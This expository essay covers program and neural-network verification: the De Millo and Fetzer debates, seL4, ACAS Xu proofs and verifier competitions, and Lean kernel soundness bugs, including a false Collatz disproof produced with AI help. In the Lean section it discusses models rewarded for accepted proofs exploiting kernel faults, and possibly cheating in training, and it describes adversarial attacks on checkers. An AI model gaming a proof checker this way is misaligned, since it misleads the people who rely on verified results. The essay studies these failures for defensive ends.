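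Another correspondent, Richard Hill, thought that these were the more expensive mistakes. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17% of maintenance time, while enhancements requested by users took 40%. Not every enhancement corrects a faulty specification, but on these figures proofs would probably have saved the organisations less time than one might hope.

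How useful a proof is therefore depends on the specification. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A specification of that payroll would be almost as hard to check as the program. A kernel is a better candidate for proof because its designers largely decide what it should do. Some requirements also need very little judgement. For example, the seL4 proofs rule out common faults such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which hardly anyone would want a kernel to do.

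De Millo and colleagues further argued that comparing a program with its specification is useful only if people derived them independently. This applies in part to seL4, because its executable specification and its C code both came from the same prototype. A design mistake in the prototype could appear in both, and comparing them would not reveal it. The comparison would still reveal mistakes the programmers made when rewriting the prototype in C.

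Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, made the more modest proposal that programmers should convince readers their programs work, as mathematicians do with theorems. In his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he complained that the journal's policy for publishing programs covered indentation and comments but did not require any argument that the program worked. He compared an unproved program to a conjecture. In a later note, he explained that readers had mistaken the letter for a rebuttal. He thought De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations but had contrasted a sensible form of engineering with the most naive form of verification.

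The paper still divides computer scientists. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that someone advised the computer scientist Harry Lewis to leave it out of a collection of classic papers, but Lewis included it. According to *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), De Millo and Lipton still stood by the paper at an event in June 2021.

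### Abstract programs and physical machines

In September 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published "Program Verification: The Very Idea". He restated its argument the following March in *Editorial Process Verification*, an exchange of letters with his critics. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which can apply to physical systems but is never conclusive. In Fetzer's view, a proof cannot guarantee what a running computer will do, because the computer is a physical system whose behaviour people can learn about only from experience.

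Ten researchers, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, replied that he was attacking a position nobody held. They knew of many papers that carefully set out the limits of verification, and pointed out that researchers had applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticised the editors for printing it. The editor in chief, Peter Denning, answered that four computer scientists had reviewed it and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

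Fetzer named Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra as people who did hold the position. Hoare had looked forward to proofs of a program, its compiler and the hardware, after which only the reliability of the electronics would limit people's confidence. With that exception Hoare conceded part of Fetzer's point, since electronics are physical. Fetzer objected to pursuing verification in the false belief that it could guarantee how a program performs, but he denied having called it useless.

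The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Researchers can prove that a chip's design, an abstract object, meets a specification, but the proof does not show that a factory built a particular chip to that design. The seL4 project accepts this and warns that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people must check them by other means. If a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, for example, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

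This can happen even when no hardware is broken, because some devices write directly to memory. A network card, for example, may copy incoming data into memory without going through the processor. If its driver gives it the wrong address, the card can overwrite the kernel. Every theorem about seL4 would still be true, but the computer would no longer be running the program that the theorems describe. Developers can reduce this risk by verifying the drivers of such devices, which requires a separate specification and proof for each one.

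Fetzer's distinction shows that some doubt always remains, but not how much. When the seL4 team extended its proof from C to machine code, it no longer had to trust the compiler, a complicated program that can contain mistakes. This reduced the doubt, though Fetzer would still have called the result relative. His argument is also no reason to prefer testing, because a cosmic ray can strike the hardware after a successful test too.

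He gave the example of missiles that reprogram themselves on the way to their targets, where nobody can write the proof in advance. He noted that a verifier would have to establish that such a program was correct while it was being constructed. Some proof tools do this for ordinary programs. As Asperti and colleagues explain, if someone proves by a suitable method that every input has an acceptable output, a tool can extract from the proof a program that finds an acceptable output for any input.

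### The model and the world

Smith's objection would apply even if the hardware never failed. Designers base both a program and its specification on the same simplified model of the world. A proof can show that the program fits this model, but not that the model is accurate. In one of his examples, the designers of a traffic light controlled by metal detectors under the road assumed that anything waiting there would contain as much metal as a car. Even if a proof showed that the light always changes when a detector responds, a cyclist could wait at red indefinitely because the bicycle might contain too little metal to trigger the detector.

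The radar station at Thule failed in this way when it reported the rising moon as a Soviet attack. Its designers' model of the sky included missiles but not the moon. Smith adds that when people first recognised the problem, they could not override the system because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Designers can add the moon to a specification after a false alarm, but they would also have had to anticipate the iceberg.

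This objection is weaker against a kernel than against a warning system. seL4 deals mostly with things its designers defined, such as messages, permissions and blocks of memory, so they had less of the outside world to overlook. Smith himself expected models to work best in fields where people have already settled which objects and relationships matter.

The model behind seL4's secrecy proof nevertheless omits timing. The proof shows only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model, so a program may still be able to learn about another program by measuring how long the computer takes to respond. Unlike the designers at Thule, the seL4 developers know about this gap and warn users of it.

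Running a warning system on seL4 would protect it against some failures. For example, the kernel could stop a faulty maintenance program from altering the radar data, provided that somebody had set the permissions correctly. But it would pass on radar reflections whether they came from the moon or a missile.

Smith describes another false alarm, in which an operator loaded a training tape simulating a Soviet attack onto a computer that then happened to replace the main one. A verified kernel can keep training data away from a live warning system, but only if somebody has thought to require it.

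## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a neural network

Nobody can read a trained neural network the way the seL4 team could read the program it was verifying, because the network consists of thousands or millions of numbers that no programmer chose. In 2017, researchers at Stanford nevertheless proved properties of 45 networks that steer a drone away from other aircraft. Researchers have since used newer programs to prove properties of a network ten thousand times larger. Another obstacle is describing the situations a proof should cover. Engineers can describe a dangerous encounter between aircraft in feet and degrees, but nobody has a comparable description of an image that contains a pedestrian.

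### Why a proof is possible

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. After training, the weights are fixed and the network is an ordinary mathematical function. In the aircraft networks, each hidden unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

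This calculation has no loops, so it always finishes and a proof about it needs no invariant. Once we know which switches are on, only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers remain. A verifier, a program for proving or refuting properties of a network, could in principle check every combination of switches by solving a set of linear inequalities for each.

### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the best action for each situation in a table of over two gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an experimental replacement, a set of 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

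Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that the drone can keep its course. The other four are weak and strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 and 3 degrees per second. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advisory and how soon the aircraft will lose their vertical separation.

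The table shows two of the ten properties in the study. In the first, the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, so the network must not choose "clear of conflict". In the second, the intruder is close and approaching from the left, so the network must choose "strong right". Angles are in radians, and positive angles are to the left.

| | Head-on encounter | Approach from the left |
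|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ (feet) | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400 |
| Direction of intruder θ | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 | 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4 |
| Relative heading ψ | ψ ≥ 3.10 | −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592 |
| Drone's speed (feet per second) | v ≥ 980 | 100 ≤ v ≤ 400 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | w ≥ 960 | 0 ≤ w ≤ 400 |
| Required scores | score(turn) < score(clear) for at least one turn | score(strong right) < score(a) for every other advisory a |

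The head-on property requires very little. A network that always chose "strong left" would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification, but that network would violate the second property.

### A proof with two switches

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1. Its first switch computes h₁ = max(0, x + 1), its second computes h₂ = max(0, x), and its output is y = h₁ − h₂. We want to prove that y is never more than 1.

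1. Propagate the bounds. Since x is at least −1, x + 1 is never negative, so the first switch never has to turn a negative number into 0. Therefore h₁ = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 2. The second switch could go either way, and all we know is that h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
2. Combine them. The largest h₁ minus the smallest h₂ is 2, so the bounds show only that y ≤ 2. This is too pessimistic, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x = 1, and h₂ is then 1.
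3. Split on the second switch. If x ≥ 0, then h₂ = x and y = (x + 1) − x = 1. If x < 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x + 1, which is less than 1. The property holds in both cases.

If we had tried to prove that y is at least 0.5, the case x < 0 would have failed. For example, x = −0.75 gives y = 0.25. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network once, but to confirm the proof they have to check the reasoning and make sure the cases cover every input.

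Each undecided switch can double the number of cases. Ten switches give up to 1,024 cases, and the 300 in an ACAS Xu network could give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on a large family of other hard problems. Nobody has found such a method.

### The 2017 results

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids most of these splits. It starts from trial values that may break the rules, such as a switch with an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, and fixes the violations one at a time. It splits on a switch only after repairing it repeatedly. Each split tightens the bounds elsewhere, and splitting on about 10% of the switches was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

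Reluplex worked on networks with 300 hidden units, whereas earlier specialised tools had managed 10 to 20. Katz and colleagues ran it on 171 combinations of a network and a property. It proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. The head-on property held for all 42 networks they tested and took an average of 11 minutes to prove for each, while the property about an approach from the left took over five hours on a single network.

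Of the 36 refutations, 35 concerned one property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers judged these violations acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The remaining refutation revealed an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. Reluplex produced valid counterexamples in both cases, but people had to decide whether the network or the property was wrong.

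The proofs also cover only the network's advice, not whether the aircraft collide. In the head-on encounter, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet apart, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would change the drone's course by less than three degrees in that time. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advisories avoids collisions, and suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of positions from which no collision can occur.

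### Larger networks and other properties

Researchers have held an annual competition for verifiers since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a contest with eight teams and 25 benchmarks, each a set of related problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

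ACAS Xu has become an easy test for verification tools. The 2026 competition used 186 pairings of a network with one of the ten original properties, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 46.

The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It runs on graphics processors and keeps bounds as formulas in the input, which are more precise than plain ranges. In the two-switch example, h₂ is never less than x, so y can be at most (x + 1) − x = 1, which proves the property without a split. The table gives the tool's results on some of the benchmarks. Parameters are the weights and constants learned in training.

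| Task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advisory suits a defined encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings nearly satisfy the grid's physical limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays in range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
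| Photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Limited changes to pixels never change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements never change the label | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Generated images of a car | 0.5–68 million | The estimated distance matches the requested one | 8 | 12 | 1 |
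| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Rewording never changes the classification | 418 | 662 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem about a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 unsettled for vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. The transformers use more complicated operations than simple switches, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy.

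### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program, so it may contain mistakes. The competition's organisers can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually can't check a reported proof, because tools don't have to produce one that a separate checker could read. Isabelle/HOL gave the seL4 team that kind of check, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal. For now, a false claim of proof earns full marks unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

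Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track in 2026. The published totals do not separate false proofs from invalid or missing counterexamples, so we cannot tell from them how often verifiers "proved" something false. Agate had by far the most penalties, 955, and its author traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. SobolBox only samples inputs to estimate the range of outputs, and its author describes its positive results as unsound.

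Some benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. One consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks, and three tools received penalties on it. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on SoundnessBench, and even α,β-CROWN received one.

The vision-transformer results show why such tests are necessary. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than any other tool. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems for which they could find a counterexample, and no competitor found one in the rest, so a program that always answered "proved" would have received full marks. ACT's answers may all be right, but the competition had no way to confirm them, and ACT received penalties on two other benchmarks.

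Vibecheck came second with no penalties, although its developers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a mistake on the next problem. If verifiers had to produce checkable proofs, it would matter much less who or what had written the verifiers.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

A bug-free verifier may still prove the wrong thing. Most verifiers model the network as calculating with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. In a common number format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 2^53 + 1. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Software that spreads a calculation over many processors may change the order, and therefore the result, from one run to the next.

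Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this difference by building networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can behave well as a mathematical function and still misclassify most inputs on a particular machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still be analysing a different function from the one the machine runs.

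This attack requires someone to build the network maliciously. In an ordinary network, rounding is more likely to matter when two scores are almost equal, and engineers could allow for that by requiring a margin between them. They would then need an upper limit on the machine's rounding error. Szász and colleagues suggest getting one by using fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point.

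Rounding has also complicated the competition. Organisers used to accept counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run every network in one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that a borderline counterexample might still be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

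Reluplex has a related weakness. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed. They repeatedly measured the accumulated error, but acknowledged that these checks did not guarantee correct results.

### Images and sentences

The aircraft networks suit formal proof because their inputs are physical quantities. Engineers who disagree about whether 1,500 feet is the right threshold still agree on what it means. Power grids have a similar advantage, since physics requires the power entering each junction to equal the power leaving it. The input to a pedestrian detector, however, is a grid of pixel values, and no known formula separates the grids that show a pedestrian from those that do not. Such a formula could itself be used as the detector. Honesty is at least as hard to define, because it depends on what the speaker believes as well as on the words.

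Researchers often prove local robustness instead. They take a labelled image x and a limit ε, and prove that the network gives the same label to every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel value i. This property can be stated without defining a pedestrian, but it doesn't require the label to be right, so a network that labelled every image "pedestrian" would be perfectly robust.

Certified accuracy partly fixes this by counting only images that the network labels correctly and robustly. Ladner and colleagues report that a network for labelling small photographs was right on 83.5% of 10,000 test images, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.0% when each pixel value could change by 2/255 of its range. It ran out of time on another 6.6%. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, accuracy was 57.2% and certified accuracy was 35.5%.

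For each certified image, no attacker who stays within the limit can change the network's label, at least in exact arithmetic. A failed search for such an attack could not prove this, however long it ran. But the certificate covers only one image, whose correct label came from a reference standard. A car's camera keeps producing new images without labels. A verifier could check each one for robustness, but that would show only that the network's answer was stable. A shadow or a turn of the pedestrian's head may also change many pixels by far more than the limit of 2/255.

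One attempt to bring back physical quantities uses a second network to generate the images. In a competition benchmark, this generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and draws a car at that distance. Another network, the estimator, estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate is close to the distance the generator received, so correctness is again defined by an inequality. However, the proof covers only pictures the generator can draw, so it leaves out fog if the generator never draws fog. If the generator draws cars at the wrong distance, the estimator may have learned the same mistake.

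Another benchmark replaces arbitrary pixel changes with camera movements, calculated from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room. These are closer to what a robot would encounter, but they are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. Even with movements this small, α,β-CROWN refuted six of the 100 properties.

The sentence filter applies the same idea to language. One of its two versions recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. The benchmark's designers reworded example sentences, partly with a language model. They converted each wording into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around the wordings of each sentence. The verifier had to prove that the filter classified every point in each box correctly. It refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties.

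Those refutations are hard to interpret, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. A proof may also fail to cover a new wording of the same question, because that wording may fall outside the box. Somebody also has to judge whether the rewordings kept the original meaning. Even a perfect filter would only recognise the question, so the chatbot could still claim to be human.

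## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

Neural-network verifiers would be easier to trust if they had to write proofs that a separate program could check. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant popular with mathematicians, already works this way. But the checker is also a program, so a person or another program has to check it too. In July 2026, Lean's checker accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, and so did a slightly outdated version of a second checker.

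### How Lean checks a proof

People and language models write Lean proofs with software that fills in details and searches for missing steps. This software can contain mistakes without doing harm, because the kernel checks its results. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel rejects an invalid proof even if faulty automation produced it.

In Lean, a statement is a type, which specifies a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose f is a proof that every number divisible by 4 is even, and d is a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. Somebody offers "f applied to 12 and d" as a proof that 12 is even. The kernel checks it as follows:

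1. It looks up f, which requires a number n and a proof that n is divisible by 4.
2. It substitutes 12 for n, so it now needs a proof that 12 is divisible by 4.
3. It looks up what d proves and finds that it matches.
4. The whole expression therefore proves that 12 is even, which matches the claim.

If somebody offered "f applied to 7 and d", step 3 would fail, because d is about 12, not 7. A kernel that omitted step 3 would accept this as a proof that 7 is even.

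A proof that 7 is even would let Lean prove any statement Q, because Lean can also prove that 7 is not even. If 7 is even, then "7 is even or Q" is true. But 7 is not even, so Q must be true. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaborative project in Lean, explains that people call a fault that allows this a soundness bug. It lets someone make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof, and then prove anything from it.

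Lean users define a new kind of object by listing the ways to build one. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel also checks these definitions and generates the rules for reasoning about the objects they define. If it accepts a faulty definition, a proof can follow every rule and still reach a contradiction.

Confidence in a Lean theorem therefore depends on the kernel, the logic it implements, and whether the theorem expresses what people meant. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware and software project in which no human ever reviews a proof, so nobody would notice if the kernel accepted a bad one.

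### The disproof

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Disproving it would require showing that at least one number never does, because it either gets stuck in a loop that doesn't include 1 or grows without limit.

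On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps that Lean would have flagged. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the fault. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. These dates come from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

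The kernel did not fully check definitions in which a new kind of object appears inside another, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. It could therefore accept something meaningless. The software that runs before the kernel does make the missing check, so people using Lean in the ordinary way would not have run into the fault.

In his postmortem, de Moura classifies this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. A proof of False can't establish that by itself, because if Lean's logic were inconsistent, even a correct kernel would accept one, and adding a check to the program would not help. To tell the two apart, somebody had to compare what the kernel did with what the rules required.

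The second checker, nanoda, is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, while the official kernel is in C++. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel omitted, but its version from a week earlier omitted a different check. The disproof combined the two faults so that it passed both programs. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and the current version no longer had it, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

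Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that the two faults were found at about the same time because models capable of finding them had recently become available.

Kumar also had a commercial reason to publicise the fault. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug? A wager* notes that he used the Collatz file in the launch of his company, which uses Candle, a rival checker with its own correctness proof, which he co-wrote. His motive doesn't weaken the evidence, because anyone could run the file and see the old kernel accept it.

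### Other faults found with AI

Six days before version 4.32.2, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program could exploit that fault only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a false proof. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which runs the untrusted code in isolation, exports the finished proof as inert data and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. Hulin's fault did not affect comparator, but the developers acknowledge in the notes for 4.32.2 that a proof exploiting the Collatz fault could pass its checks.

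Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more faults. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after adversarial testing with the company's internal models. The table lists these three faults, based on Lean's account, along with the two from July.

| Fixed in | Fault | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | Incomplete check, usable only from inside the kernel's own process | Comparator |
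| 4.32.2 | Incomplete check on one kind of definition | Current nanoda, but not lean4lean, a third checker that copied this part of the kernel |
| 4.34.0 | Some answers depended on which questions the kernel had answered before | nanoda |
| 4.34.0 | The kernel continued when it should have rejected a term | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 4.34.0 | A counter in the memory management could overflow | Any kernel not built on Lean's runtime, the software that supports running Lean programs |

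Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how an error in Lean's text handling made it display a nonsensical proof as checked.

Only deliberately constructed input could trigger the three September faults, so they give little reason to doubt theorems that people had proved in good faith. But if developers reward a language model whenever the kernel accepts its proof, they also reward it for finding a fault in the kernel. Max, one of the two people behind the wager, thinks it unclear whether OpenAI's models found faults only in deliberate tests or also while cheating during training. According to Lean's notes, adversarial testing uncovered all three September faults.

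### Several independent kernels

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three ways to gain confidence in a kernel: recheck its proofs with an independent verifier, keep it small enough for people to check, or prove it correct in a further theory.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes the usual case for the first, which is that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. The table only partly supports this. Nanoda shared one of the September faults, and lean4lean shared the Collatz fault because its author had adapted the official kernel's treatment of definitions. Redundant aircraft programs can share mistakes in the same way.

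Kumar's file shows that two kernels can accept the same false proof even when their bugs are different. If the bugs are independent, an accidental error in a proof is very unlikely to get past both kernels. But somebody who knows a bug in each may be able to write a proof that exploits both bugs, and it would pass every time. Adding kernels still helps, because the attacker has to find a bug in each one and exploit them all in the same proof.

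The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, now compares more than a dozen checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* reports that version 4.35.0 of the official kernel gave the right result on every test, rejecting 97 and accepting 150. The tests can cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of. Not all the checkers are independent, since the list in Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* includes two versions of some programs.

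AI can now write new kernels quickly, though not always correctly. An agent running on Claude Code wrote an entire kernel in a new programming language. Its description calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* lists two wrong results among the 97 tests the kernel should have rejected, and no verdict on another 11. Kernels written by the same model may also share the same errors.

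In November 2026, several kernels checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced a day later that they had full confidence in the proof. They had exported it as inert data and run it through checkers written in different programming languages.

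*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the official kernel was still rechecking the full export on 22 November, though the library had compiled without errors and other checkers had accepted the export. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, put the chance that something was wrong at about zero, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. His confidence seems reasonable, because a false proof would have had to pass all these programs after the summer's faults had made their developers more careful. But it depends entirely on the programs, since nobody had read the proof.

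### A kernel small enough to read

Lean's designers kept the kernel small so that people could trust it without trusting everything else. De Moura released Lean as open source, so outsiders could read the kernel too, but the Collatz fault remained until Kumar's AI-assisted attack. A short program can still be hard to understand, and the rules for definitions are among the hardest parts of Lean's logic.

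The kernel also depends on code that people reading the kernel might not think to check. One of the September faults was in the runtime's memory management. Lean now requires a recent version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results unsound in rare cases.

Developers could remove some of these dependencies, but the kernel would be slower. In the most basic form of arithmetic, a whole number is either zero or the successor of another number, so 1,000,000 is a chain of a million successors. Multiplying 1,000 by 1,000 in this form takes about a million small steps, while an ordinary arithmetic routine does it almost instantly. Lean's kernel has optional extensions for numbers and text that avoid such chains, but anyone who uses them has to trust the extra code.

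Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, does not gloat, because people have found such bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant that checked seL4.

### A checker that is itself proved correct

Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, tried to establish in advance that a powerful prover could be trusted. He wrote that having a prover verify itself would be like asking someone "Do you ever lie?" To avoid this problem, he built eleven checkers, called Level 1 to Level 11, as part of a system named Milawa. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps of logic. Each higher level accepts new kinds of step, so its proofs can be shorter.

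Davis defined a level as faithful if every formula it accepts also has a Level 1 proof. He then established that Level 11 is faithful:

1. He used Level 11 to construct proofs that each of the other levels, and Level 11 itself, is faithful. He did not yet trust these proofs.
2. A program translated the proof about Level 2 into primitive steps, and Level 1 checked it. Anything Level 2 accepts therefore has a Level 1 proof.
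3. The program translated the proof about Level 3 into steps that Level 2 could check. Since Level 2 is faithful, a Level 1 proof that Level 3 is faithful must exist.
4. The same argument carried up the remaining levels to Level 11.

If Level 11 had made a mistake in the first stage, a lower level should have rejected the translated proof. People therefore need to trust only Level 1, which Davis wrote simply enough to check by reading. He agreed with De Millo and colleagues that proofs about programs are too long and boring to attract careful readers, but he found a small program that people could realistically read.

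Davis named three things that still need attention. The computer may make a mistake, so he recommended rechecking proofs on machines of different designs. People must also be confident that the logic proves only true statements and that the checking program is correct. For Level 1, ordinary argument has to convince them of both.

Mario Carneiro is trying to do something similar for Lean. His checker, lean4lean, is written in Lean, so he can prove theorems about it in Lean, and he reports that the work has uncovered one soundness bug. But he has proved only parts of the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) had warned that an older proof about Lean's logic no longer applied directly to Lean 4, partly because of the kind of definition involved in the Collatz case. The Collatz fault was therefore in a part of Lean that nobody had yet proved correct, much as seL4's known defects have been in its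 unverified code.

Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, were among those that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the communities' full statement, in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent. This is a much stronger assurance than passing 97 tests.

Another program also has to check the proof that the checker is correct. Con-leche is a Lean program, so its correctness proof is probably a Lean proof too. If so, a fault in the official kernel could have let a mistake in it through. Checking the proof with several kernels can reduce that risk if they don't share the fault.

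A correctness proof for a program written in Lean may also not cover the runtime. Lean4lean and con-leche presumably both use the runtime, so a proof about their code would not necessarily have ruled out the memory fault in the table. Jason Rute had made the general point on Lean's discussion forum over a year earlier. He wanted a tool for judging possibly dishonest proofs, but noted that wary users would trust even a formally verified tool only as far as they trusted everything it depended on (Rute, 2025).

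### How people caught the false disproof

According to the wager's account, anyone who reviewed Kumar's file could see the cheat, and so could Claude. People had good reason to look closely, because the claim was sensational and concerned a problem that mathematicians had studied for decades.

Human judgement helped in deciding where to look, but much less was needed to establish that the kernel was broken. Gopinathan's short proof of False was enough, because no sound checker should accept such a proof, and seeing this requires no knowledge of the Collatz conjecture. Machines can search for these proofs too, and an OpenAI agent produced two from one of the September faults. But a search that finds nothing may have missed a fault in the kernel.

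Max bet $256 that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator, and that experts will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Thomas, who reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, bet against it. He expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks a proof built around one will usually look wrong when experts examine it with other tools. For example, if somebody writes the faulty definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

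Thomas is more worried about a small trick hidden in a very large proof. His defence also depends on experts choosing to investigate, which they would do for the Riemann hypothesis but might not for a routine claim about a company's software. If the claim happened to be true, there would be no counterexample to expose the false proof.

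## OpenAI's mathematics catalogue and AI-written verified software

Even a flawless proof checker guarantees only the formal statement in the file. Somebody has to translate the intended theorem or requirement into that statement, and a mistake in this formalization can turn a hard problem into an easy one. In 2026 AI systems began to write formal proofs faster than people could read them, so the translation is now often the part people most need to read.

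### Formal statements that look right

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a drug pump with a countdown timer never gives more than 10 units in any second. The engineer writes this in Lean:

```
theorem pump_safe (timer dose : ℕ → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ t, timer (t + 1) < timer t) :
    ∀ t, dose t ≤ 10
```

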